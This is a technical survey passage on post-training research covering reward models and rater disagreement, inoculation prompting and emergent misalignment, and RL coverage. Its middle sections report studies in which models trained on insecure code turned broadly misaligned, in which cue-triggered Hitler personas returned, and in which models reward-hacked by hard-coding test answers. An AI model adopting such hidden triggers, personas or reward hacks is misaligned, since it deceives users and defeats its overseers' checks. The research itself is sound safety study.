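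Soft labels also lose information. If five raters strongly prefer one answer and five strongly prefer the other, the best-fitting score gap between the answers is zero. The gap is also zero if ten indifferent raters pick at random and happen to split evenly. Either answer would satisfy the indifferent raters, but half of the divided raters will strongly dislike whichever answer the model gives. Asking everyone again would distinguish the two cases, because indifferent raters would often change their choices, but a single proportion per pair can't record those changes.

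### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but does not reach the reward model. It could be who the rater is, which instructions they followed, or a lapse of attention. They proved that an ordinary reward model deals with hidden context by an implicit vote. Given unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, and a model that can represent any set of scores, it ranks the responses in a set $\mathcal{A}$ by their Borda count:

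$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}} P(a \succ b)$$

This is the average chance that a random rater prefers response $a$ to another response in the set. Suppose that six of ten raters rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and the other four rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 6–4, and B beats C by 10–0. Averaged over its two rivals, A wins 60% of votes, B wins 70% and C wins 20%. The reward model therefore ranks B first, with a reward about 0.3 higher than A's, although most raters prefer A to B. Without C in the set, A would rank first. Soft labels do not prevent this reversal, since the model in this example is already fitted to the exact vote splits.

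The Borda count also does not account for how much each rater cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that mentioning the grant reduces the benefit to 80% of users by 1 unit and increases it for the other 20% by 20 units. The average benefit rises by 3.2 units, but four in five comparisons favour leaving the grant out, so the reward model scores the omission higher by $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reliably fix this using comparisons alone, because for any method there are groups of raters whose average benefit would rank the responses differently. They also warn that giving more weight to intense preferences could let a small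 group with extreme views dominate.

A partial remedy is to have the reward model predict a distribution of scores for each response. One version outputs a mean and a variance, and another outputs a probability for each of several fixed scores. Training maximises the probability that a score drawn from the chosen response's distribution is higher than one drawn from the rejected response's.

They tested this on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which raters judged half of the comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. A model trained on both halves is not given the objective each rater was applying. When the mean-and-variance version trained on the helpfulness half, the responses explained 89% of the variance in its scores. The figure was 77% for the harmlessness half, but only 53% for the two together. Developers can use the share of variance explained to detect that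 hidden context matters in a dataset, but not to identify the context.

The researchers then gave the reward models pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful help. The distributional rows below are for the version with fixed scores.

| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
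| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, scored by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, scored by 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a distribution did not help by itself. When responses were scored by the mean, the new model ranked the harmful response first more often than the ordinary model did. The improvement came from using a score near the bottom of each response's predicted range, which penalises responses that are good by one standard and terrible by another. But the same rule would make the Pell Grant problem worse. It would favour leaving the grant out, because mentioning it is the option that divides users, and its worst outcome is a small loss.

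### Margins for strength of preference

Some developers have asked raters how strongly they prefer a response. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's raters marked each chosen response as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. Meta turned the rating into a margin $m$, larger for stronger preferences, and subtracted it inside the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big)$$

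With a margin of 1, a gap of 3 between the scores of two responses gives the same loss as a gap of 2 would without the margin. Meta found that adding the margin improved its helpfulness reward model, especially on pairs where one response was clearly better. The final reward model agreed with raters on 80.7% of the "significantly better" pairs in Meta's helpfulness test, but only 54.7% of the pairs with a negligible difference.

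Meta dropped the margin a year later. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that the margin's benefit had shrunk as preference data grew. This result concerns accuracy and does not show that more data had recovered the information the margin had carried.

A margin records how strongly one rater prefers a response, so it could in principle help with the Pell Grant problem, but the effect is small. If the students who need the grant get a margin of 3 and everyone else gets 0, the score gap that minimizes the loss falls only from 1.39 to about 1.12, and the reward model still gives the higher score to the answer that leaves the grant out.

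Later work has kept the margin but dropped the strength ratings. In *ChARM*, Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025) train reward models for role-playing chatbots. They consider strength ratings too expensive to collect, so they compute the margin from how much more probability the model itself assigns to the chosen response than to the rejected one. This can make training more efficient, but the margin then reflects the model's confidence and adds no information about the raters.

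### Separating quality from disagreement

A reward model that outputs a mean and a variance could, in theory, tell a mediocre response from a divisive one. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, show why comparisons are not enough to train it. If two responses have mean rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ and standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, the chance that a rater prefers the first is

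$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same number leaves this unchanged. Means of 1 and 0 with standard deviations of 1 predict that 76% of raters will prefer the first response, and so do means of 10 and 0 with standard deviations of 10. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model avoids the problem by assuming a fixed amount of noise. In practice the difficulty goes further, because most prompts come with only two responses. One observed proportion then has to determine two means and two standard deviations, and the model must guess the rest from other prompts.

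The solution in this work is to add labels for single responses. An anchor label records whether a response is above some fixed standard $\tau$. With two standards, each response has two equations for its two unknowns:

$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1$$

Here $z_k$ is the normal score for the share of judgements that put the response above $\tau_k$. Suppose the standards are $\tau_1 = -1$ and $\tau_2 = 1$. If 84% of judgements put a response above the lower standard and 50% put it above the higher one, then $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 2. If the 84% were 98% instead, the mean would still be 1 but the standard deviation would be about 1.

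Fang, Han and colleagues trained Llama 3 reward models on four datasets with several judgements per pair. They compared the anchored model with a mean-and-variance model without anchors and with Bradley-Terry models trained on soft and on majority labels. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, 3-billion-parameter models trained on the dataset MultiPref scored 71.7% with soft labels, 75.9% with majority labels, 73.2% with mean and variance but no anchors, and up to 82.1% with anchors. On another dataset, HelpSteer3, soft labels did better than majority labels (79.4% against 77.7%), and the best anchored model scored 83.8%.

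Soft labels therefore do not reliably make a reward model more accurate, but they do more to improve its confidence estimates. On a separate test of human preferences, the MultiPref model had a Brier score (the average squared error of its predicted probabilities) of 0.295 with majority labels and 0.236 with soft labels. Always answering 50% would score 0.25.

The gain from anchors is harder to interpret because the anchor labels came from a strong existing reward model or from DeepSeek's V4 models acting as judges, and none of the baselines had access to them. Some of the improvement may come from learning a better judge's preferences. The anchors also contain little information about how much people disagree, because they derive from one AI judge's scores and not from several people's.

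### Diffusion and ordinal reward models

A normal distribution, described by a mean and a variance, has only one peak, so it cannot represent raters split into two camps. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) replaced the reward model's last layer with a small diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a set of reward scores. Repeating this 32 times for the same response gives 32 sets of scores, which can cluster around several values.

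The diffusion model averaged 66.2 over five benchmarks, compared with 64.1 for a model that predicts fixed quantiles and 62.3 for one that gives conventional scores. All three started from the same underlying model and were trained on the same data. But Skywork-Reward-V2, a conventional reward model of similar size trained on different data, scored 76.9, so better data can matter much more than the form of the output.

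The more relevant test used HelpSteer2, where several people rated the same response from 0 to 4. For helpfulness, the model's predicted distribution was on average 0.80 points from the raters' distribution, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that used the dataset's overall distribution for every response. The model predicted several separate peaks for 63.2% of the responses that raters had scored both low and high, but also for 37.6% of those on which raters differed by at most one point, so it often predicts a split where there is none.

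*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses a simpler design. The model reads a response and assigns a probability to each rating from 1 to 9, using the probabilities it already gives to those digits as its next token. Training maximises the chance that the chosen response gets a higher rating than the rejected one:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sum_{i=1}^{9} p(i \mid x,y_w) \sum_{j<i} p(j \mid x,y_l)$$

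On an identical 32-billion-parameter model, switching from this loss to Bradley-Terry lowered scores by between 1.1 and 2.1 points on each benchmark. In a test on role-play data, however, the ordinal model scored 64.3 overall, barely above the 64.2 of a Bradley-Terry model with a margin. The plain Bradley-Terry model scored 63.5. Adding labels that marked responses as good, normal or bad raised the ordinal model's score to 65.4.

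The ordinal model was trained on about 130,000 pairs from datasets that give a single winner for each. It can represent disagreement, but its training data did not include how raters had split on any pair. A wide distribution may reflect conflicting labels on similar pairs, or only the model's uncertainty.

### Judges that report probabilities

Developers increasingly use language models as judges in place of human raters, and they usually train these judges to pick the better of two responses. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) instead trained judges to state the probability that a population would prefer one response to the other.

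They compared two ways to spend 50,000 judgements. One was to collect ten for each of 5,000 prompts and use SFT to teach the judge the resulting proportions. The other was to collect one for each of 50,000 prompts and use RL, with a reward based on the Brier score:

$$R = 1 - (p - y)^2$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the judge outputs, and $y$ is 1 or 0 depending on which response the single rater preferred. The average reward is highest when $p$ matches the proportion of the population that prefers the response, even though the judge never sees that proportion. If 60% of the population prefers a response, a judge that outputs 0.6 receives an average reward of 0.76, while one that outputs 1 receives 0.60.

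The judge trained with RL on single judgements of many prompts did better than the judge trained with SFT. With Google's Gemma 2 9B as the base model, the mean squared error against the true proportions was 0.076 for RL and 0.097 for SFT. Rescaling the untrained judge's confidence gave an error of 0.084, also lower than with SFT. The RL judge agreed with the majority in 87% of cases, compared with 83% for the SFT judge. Li and colleagues credit the larger variety of prompts, although the two judges also differed in training method.

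This suggests that developers can learn about disagreement without paying ten people to judge every pair. But the "population" was one AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing randomly assigned personas, and disagreements between these personas may not resemble those between people. The researchers also checked their judges against three human experts, but they measured agreement with the experts' majority and so did not test the probabilities against human judgments.

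### Whether RL uses the uncertainty

Even a perfect estimate of disagreement has no effect on the policy unless the RL stage uses it. Standard RL maximises average reward. If the reward for a response is a distribution with mean $\bar r(x,y)$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\mathbb{E}[r \mid x,y]\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\bar r(x,y)\big]$$

so drawing rewards at random from the distribution has the same objective as using the mean. A response that everyone finds acceptable and one that half of people love and half hate can receive the same reward.

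Most distributional reward models are designed to reduce the distribution to its mean. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* uses the weighted average of the nine ratings, and the diffusion model averages its 32 draws by default. Wang and colleagues used the diffusion model as the reward for RL on an 8-billion-parameter model from the Tülu 3 project. The trained model scored 74.8 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, compared with 73.6 and 71.5 when two conventional reward models were used instead. Modelling the whole distribution may therefore give a slightly better mean.

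They also tried using the spread directly. Subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from each response's mean improved the choice between candidate responses by less than 0.4 percentage points in every setting. On one benchmark, declining to judge the most uncertain 30% of cases raised accuracy on the rest by 4.6 to 7.3 points. The spread seems more useful for deciding which judgements a person should check than for ranking responses.

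Experiments by Fang, Han and colleagues suggest that disagreement can still affect RL through the mean. They trained a 1-billion-parameter policy against their MultiPref reward models and graded the results with a separate, larger reward model. Soft-label, majority-label and unanchored variance models did about equally well at picking the best of several responses. Under RL, policies trained with majority-label and unanchored variance models soon got worse through reward hacking, while those trained with anchored models stayed stable. The researchers do not report the same rapid decline for soft labels. A plausible reason is that majority labels train the reward model to assign large score gaps to contested pairs, and RL exploits those gaps much more than picking one of several responses does. However, the experiments covered only one small policy, and no human judged the results.

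*Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) built disagreement into the reward. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to answer medical and scientific questions, and AI judges scored each answer from 1 to 5 against a list of criteria. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and RL reinforced those that scored above the average of the eight.

Their first technique weights each judge by its confidence. It computes a mean rating $E$ and a variance from the probabilities that a judge gives to the five possible ratings, then sets the judge's weight to $1/(1+\text{variance})$. If one judge puts all its probability on 4, it has a weight of 1. If another splits its probability equally between 1 and 5, it has a mean of 3, a variance of 4 and a weight of 0.2. The weighted average of the two is 3.83, while a plain average would be 3.5.

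The other technique drops answers on which the judges disagree. If two ratings differ by more than a set share of the scale, the answer's reward becomes the average of the rest of the group, so the answer doesn't affect the update. The best threshold for medicine was 30% of the scale (1.2 points), which removed about 5% of answers. The table gives scores on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations.

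| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.257 |
| Best single judge | 0.339 |
| Average of Gemini and DeepSeek judges | 0.307 |
| The same, dropping disagreements | 0.347 |
| Confidence-weighted DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini judges | 0.330 |
| The same, dropping disagreements | 0.364 |

Neither averaging nor confidence weighting beat the best single judge until the researchers also dropped the examples on which the judges disagreed. GPT-4o-mini had served as both a training judge and the grader, but the ranking held when the researchers switched to a different grader.

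The size of the effect is uncertain. Dropping disagreements without confidence weighting helped the first pair of judges, but scored only 0.295 with DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, well below either judge alone. In a smaller test with the first pair, the score was 0.314 with no answers removed, 0.273 with 2% removed and 0.330 with 5% removed. There is no obvious reason for removing 2% to do worst, so differences between training runs may explain much of the pattern. The HealthBench confidence intervals do not account for such differences. On science questions, where the researchers repeated each run five times, their method scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, which is not a statistically significant gain.

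This method uses disagreement only to decide what to ignore. Liu, Harrington and colleagues warn that it could discard cases where one judge correctly notices a safety problem that the others miss. People's concerns can be overlooked in the same way, as when OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o despite some expert testers' doubts. The filter also does not penalise the answers it removes, so the policy gets no signal to stop writing them.

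### How much disagreement is error

The results from *Judging the Judges* support the objection that raters often disagree because some of them are wrong. If each of five raters independently picks the better response 80% of the time, their majority is right 94% of the time. A reward model that learned to reproduce the individual votes would learn the raters' mistakes.

According to Siththaranjan and colleagues, averaging is harmless if hidden context adds the same kind of random, independent noise to every response, because the ordinary reward model then ranks responses by their average benefit. Tiredness or careless clicking might roughly fit this description. The Pell Grant example does not, because the disagreement concerns one particular kind of answer and depends on who is asking.

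Patterns in real disagreement suggest that random noise explains only part of it. Wang and colleagues found that 24% of the responses in HelpSteer2 had both low and high ratings for helpfulness, and 28% had ratings in separate clusters. In MultiPref, raters took opposite sides on 46% of pairs when judging overall quality, but agreed completely on 87% when judging harmlessness. Raters who were equally careless on both questions would not produce such a large difference between them.

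However, clusters do not prove that both groups of raters have a valid view. A few ratings can look clustered by chance. HelpSteer2's ratings for correctness were almost as clustered as those for helpfulness, although correctness is mostly a matter of fact. One likely cause is that some raters noticed mistakes that others missed. Averaging would handle this kind of error badly, because the raters who noticed the mistake may be the minority. Distinguishing a careless rater from an observant one, or from one with different values, takes information that a vote count lacks, such as the raters' reasons, their choices on other pairs, or a second judgement from the same person.

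## Experiments that restore the missing context of demonstrations

A preference pair includes a rejected response for comparison, but a demonstration is a single response, and SFT uses no information about how it was written. The contractor who wrote "The president is Cyril Ramaphosa" may have dropped a draft that advised checking a recent source, perhaps because the guidelines asked for short answers. Without such details, the example could teach the model who the president is, to answer in one sentence, or to give a name whether or not it knows the right one. These lessons all produce the same response to this prompt but different responses to others.

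Researchers have tested whether adding context to the training prompt changes which lesson a model learns.

### Insecure code with and without a reason

The cleanest test keeps the responses fixed and changes only the request. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which each response contained a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. The model then gave harmful answers, including praise for Nazis, to questions that had nothing to do with code. They called this emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives the rates they found as 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance.

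The control paired the same code with user messages that asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a secure coding course. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned. The proposed explanation, recounted in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), was that writing flawed code on request does not imply malicious intent.

The added context limited how far the training generalized, but it did not remove the behavior the models were trained on. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained on the educational version of the data still wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the original.

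Later experiments make the result less clear-cut. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the educational data, it gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight questions in their usual form. When they wrapped the same questions in a classroom request, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero. GPT-4o reached only 0.3% with the same wrapper. Nadaf found no protection in Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, which gave 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers after training on the plain insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. The first training step pushed this model slightly harder towards misaligned answers when the educational request was absent, but the difference did not show in its answers 375 steps later.

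Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, suggest why such a narrow task can have such broad effects. They reproduced the insecure-code result at OpenAI and found a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o that they associate with a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. RL with a grader that rewarded wrong answers also caused emergent misalignment, although a grader supplies only one number per response. The model therefore probably already had the broad pattern, and training only had to select it. On this account, an educational request matters because the same code then fits a different character.

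### Inoculation prompting

Two groups independently turned this idea into a training method they called inoculation prompting. Developers add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the behaviour they do not want the model to adopt, then remove the instruction after training.

Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model would normally pick up both habits, but when the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", it later answered in English and still often used capitals. They then added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts for three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, including the insecure code. Misalignment fell sharply in all three cases, and the models kept the narrow habit that each dataset taught. One of the datasets contained only odd artistic tastes,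 such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, so demonstrations do not have to be harmful to cause the problem.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) asked whether models could learn a useful skill from flawed data. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on programs that passed one visible test by hard-coding its answer. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote more correct programs after training than before, even though every training example was a hack. The method also reduced sycophancy on a mathematics task, toxicity in replies to Reddit posts, and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews.

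In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, a strong instruction cut emergent misalignment in three 6.9-billion-parameter models from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%.

### Why the instruction works

SFT updates a model most strongly on text to which the model assigns low probability, and a well-chosen instruction raises the probability of the demonstrations before training begins. Tan and colleagues propose that training then puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general.

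Wichers and colleagues put this into a rough formula. Let $T(M,C)$ be how strongly a model $M$ shows a trait with prompt $C$. The original model is $M_0$, the model trained with the instruction is $M_s$, and $T^*$ is how strongly the demonstrations show the trait. With $C_0$ for the normal prompt and $C_s$ for the prompt with the instruction,

$$T(M_s,C_0) - T(M_0,C_0) = k\,\big[T^* - T(M_0,C_s)\big]$$

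where $k$ is the share of the learned change that carries over to normal prompts. Suppose the demonstrations show a trait at 90 on a 100-point scale, and the original model shows it at 10 normally and at 80 when instructed. If $k=1$, training with the instruction raises the trait by only 10 points, to 20. Training without it would raise the trait to 90.

This predicts that instructions work best when they already bring out the behaviour before training. Across four tests, the correlation between how strongly an instruction did this and how well it worked ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. In a fifth, the base model did not follow any of the instructions, so the prediction could not help choose among them. The formula also explains some failures. When the researchers tried to teach empathy without playfulness, asking for playful responses made the model more empathetic too, and it then learned little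 of either.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) applies the same reasoning to preference training. If $\pi_0$ is the model before training, the reward left to explain is

$$r_{\text{left}}(x,y) = r_{\text{observed}}(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x,C_s)}{\pi_0(y\mid x,C_0)}$$

The likelier the instruction makes a response, the less of its reward is left for training to act on.

An experiment by Tan and colleagues supports the idea that the instruction must lead the model to expect the behaviour. They taught a Qwen model to answer in German when the prompt was "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob". They then trained it on German answers alone. When the prompt in this second round was neutral, the model began to answer in German even as Bob, but when the training prompt was "You are Alice", it still answered in Spanish as Bob. Without the first round, training with "You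 are Alice" did not have this protective effect.

The model may instead tie everything it learns to whatever text appears in every training prompt. Riché and Warncke (2026) tested this with seven setups in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. Irrelevant statements, such as one about the rotation of Venus, sometimes suppressed traits too, and fixed instructions often suppressed the wanted trait along with the unwanted one. When they used thousands of rewordings so that no fixed text appeared in every prompt, the wanted trait usually returned, but in most setups the unwanted one partly returned too. With insecure code, rewording removed the benefit entirely. However, they ran each condition only once, and other experiments found that relevant instructions did better than irrelevant ones. An instruction's meaning and its repetition both seem to matter, in proportions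 that vary between datasets.

The instruction can work even if it describes the data falsely or makes little sense. Nobody wrote the insecure code out of malice, although the instruction described "a malicious, evil assistant". In another experiment by Tan and colleagues, GPT-4.1 learned to prefer owls from number lists written by a model that preferred them. An instruction to hate owls prevented this, but an instruction to love birds did not.

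Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replaced the instruction with a small set of additional weights. They trained these weights to produce only the unwanted trait, attached them while the model learned from the mixed data, and then discarded them. Across nine setups, the basic version suppressed unwanted traits more strongly than instructions did but kept less of the wanted ones, although the uncertainty was large. It also worked for behaviour that no prompt could elicit, such as writing in an unfamiliar cipher. These methods seem to work by supplying another source for the behaviour during training, rather than an accurate explanation of it. The experiments therefore do not show how much models would gain from true records of who wrote each demonstration and why.

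### Behaviour that returns with a cue

An inoculated model may still show the unwanted behaviour when a prompt resembles the training instruction. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching details of Adolf Hitler's life, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Some models were trained with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The researchers then asked each model its name, using the same answer format as the 90 examples. The table shows how often the reply included "Hitler".

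| System prompt during the test | Trained without the instruction | Trained with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 1% or less in most runs |
| "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" | 0% | Nearly 100% |
| "When roleplaying, be funny!" | 69% | 0% to 90%, depending on the run |

Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often brought the persona back. When the training instruction was instead about answering as a well-known person from the 20th century, a much narrower range of prompts did so. Harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" elicited misaligned answers from models inoculated against insecure code, but not from the original model.

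Developers would struggle to guess such triggers, but *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes one way to narrow the search. In Qwen2.5 models, a prompt was more likely to revive a behaviour if it produced internal activity similar to the training instruction's. This similarity predicted revival better than similarity in wording or meaning did, but the evidence is correlational and covers only two behaviours.

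Researchers have tried to make the triggers harder to activate by accident. In *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), some instructions contained a password. The correct password elicited the most misalignment from models trained on harmful advice, but instructions with the wrong password or none also elicited some. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) uses a learned label in place of ordinary words. No typed prompt brought back much of the behaviour on one set of reward hacks, but on a separate coding task, plain descriptions of the hack still brought it back in two of three models.

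Moving the instruction to an earlier stage did not solve the problem either. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes models first trained on a "quarantine" token during midtraining, a stage between pre-training and post-training. A prompt containing the token raised measured misalignment from 0.21 to 0.51, and negating the prompt often did not prevent the increase.

Inoculation also made two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested more willing to misbehave when asked. Results depend heavily on wording. For sycophancy, an instruction that began "Behave as if" worked much better than the same one beginning "Respond as if". Suppressing a behaviour also does not teach the model a better one. Correcting a user's false claim requires a model to find the right answer as well as to stop agreeing, and *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that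 inoculated models rarely made such corrections.

### Facts the model does not know

Sometimes the missing context is whether the model already knows what a demonstration states. Training on "The president is Cyril Ramaphosa" gives a model practice in recall if it learned this fact in pre-training. If it didn't, it is practicing stating something it has no basis for, and may learn to hallucinate, or present invented claims as fact.

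Gekhman and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They trained models to answer factual questions without a reference text, and varied the share of examples that contained new facts. The models learned new facts much more slowly than facts that fitted what they already knew, and their tendency to hallucinate rose linearly as they learned the new ones. Stopping training early should therefore limit this increase. *Gradual Learning* (2024) cites related work in which training only on questions the model could probably already answer gave higher test accuracy than training on all of them.

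*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews two proposed mechanisms by which training on new facts leads to hallucination. One is that models answer unfamiliar questions the way they were trained to answer other unfamiliar questions. If those training answers confidently gave a name, the model will do the same, and training it to admit ignorance on such examples should help. The other is that learning a new fact makes the words of the answer more likely even in unrelated contexts. A model that has just learned about Ramaphosa might name him as the president of another country.

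Developers can recover part of this context with little effort by asking the model each question before training, then dropping or changing the examples it gets wrong. They would have to repeat the check for every model, since a fact that is new to one may be familiar to another. Careful records of how a contractor found the answer would not be enough, because they don't show which facts the model already knows.

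### Demonstrations with reasoning attached

A demonstration can also include its own explanation. Dubiński and colleagues had Qwen3-32B give deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction describing this as a game. The model reasoned before answering, so its text could include a harmless motive, such as the user wanting a wrong answer. The researchers then trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on these examples and tested it with the original instruction in place.

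| Training examples | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Answers written without reasoning | 18.4% |
| Answers written after reasoning, with the reasoning removed | 6.3% |
| Answers with the full reasoning | 3.1% |

The explanations helped, but most of the improvement came before they were included. The researchers suggest that the empty markers left where the reasoning had been may have affected the results. Answers written after reasoning may also differ in ways that matter. The effect was weaker in the same comparison with Qwen3-32B as the trained model.

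Written descriptions do not seem to be a good substitute for demonstrations. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) trained two models on documents about a charter of desired behaviour. For some clauses, it replaced documents that demonstrated the behaviour with an equal amount of text that described models following the clause. Midtraining then helped less on those clauses in both models. However, describing good behaviour is different from explaining it, and this experiment did not compare demonstrations with and without reasons.

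### Whether the context survives reinforcement learning

Most of these experiments stop after SFT, but released models usually go through RL as well. Dubiński and colleagues imitated one feature of RL by training models on wrong trivia answers they had written themselves. With the exact training instruction, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers and 21.6% after training on another model's. For Qwen3-32B, the rates were 12.0% and 12.1%.

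Inoculation can work during RL. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models exploited a loophole on nearly every attempt while the inoculation instruction was in the prompt, and almost never after researchers removed it. Anthropic has reported that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75–90% in its production RL. *Alex Mallen's Shortform* notes that general instructions worked well there, while the SFT experiments needed instructions that described the particular misbehaviour. Riché and colleagues warn that in RL, an instruction to misbehave can lead the model to explore more bad strategies.

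In all of these RL runs, the instruction was present while the model learned the behaviour. These runs do not test whether context added during SFT still has an effect after later RL on ordinary prompts. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that fine-tuning on synthetic documents did not protect models from the emergent misalignment that reward hacking causes. This result is discouraging, though it concerns documents rather than demonstrations.

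RL could preserve a hidden behaviour or make it reappear. Training can only discourage what the model writes, so a behaviour that needs a rare cue may never be penalised. If an RL task rewards the same behaviour, the model can learn it again under ordinary prompts, with no instruction to account for it. To check, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same demonstrations, one with the context and one without, put both through identical RL, and test them with and without the original cue.

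## Experiments on coverage at the two handoffs into reinforcement learning

RL acts only on the responses a model generates during training, so its results depend on coverage at both handoffs into RL. The SFT model must generate good responses often enough for RL to reinforce them, and the reward model must stay accurate as the policy begins to generate responses unlike those in the preference data.

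### Prompts that teach nothing

A common algorithm for RLVR is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of $g$ responses. The advantage of a response is its reward minus the group's average:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{g}\sum_{j=1}^{g} r_j$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two of eight answers are correct, the average score is 0.25, so the correct answers get an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. If all eight are wrong or all eight are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

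If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of an uninformative group is $(1-p)^g + p^g$. For groups of eight, this gives:

| Pass rate on the prompt | All eight fail | All eight succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | about 0% |
| 5% | 66% | about 0% |
| 20% | 17% | about 0% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 95% | about 0% | 66% |

Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, calculate that most groups are uninformative when the pass rate is below 8.3% for groups of eight samples or 4.2% for groups of 16. Doubling the group size therefore only halves the threshold.

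The same arithmetic applies to faults. If a model misbehaves in 1% of its responses to a prompt, 92% of groups of eight responses contain no example of the misbehavior for RL to discourage.

Two models with the same average pass rate can differ greatly in how many of their groups are uninformative. Suppose one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but every group from the first model is uninformative, compared with fewer than 1% of groups from the second. Pass@64 distinguishes them because, with 64 attempts per problem, the first model stays at 50% while the second gets close to 100%.

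### SFT scores that mislead

Developers often choose the SFT checkpoint with the best benchmark score as the starting point for RL. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested this practice on mathematics with hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters. In one comparison using Llama 3 8B, SFT on diverse examples without repeats produced a score 5% lower than SFT on repeated examples. After RL, the model trained on the diverse examples scored 5.94% higher than the one trained on repeated examples.

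In most of the experiments, training for two epochs (passes through the data) on half of the examples gave better results than one epoch on all of them, both before and after RL. But models trained for eight epochs on the same data scored better before RL than models trained for two, and worse after it. Selecting the shortest examples had a similar effect. These examples were closer to what the model already wrote, so its scores rose quickly, but RL then raised them less.

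Results also varied between models. SFT substantially raised Qwen3-4B's scores, but after RL, several of the fine-tuned versions scored lower than the base model trained with RL alone. Among the datasets that Kang and colleagues selected by length, only those that included the longest examples clearly improved Qwen3-4B's final score.

The model's loss on held-out demonstrations and its pass@k at a large k (here 64) both predicted the final result better than pass@1. With heavy repetition, benchmark accuracy kept rising while the model became worse at predicting demonstrations it had not seen. The table shows how closely the ranking predicted by each measure matched the ranking after RL, where 1 is a perfect match.
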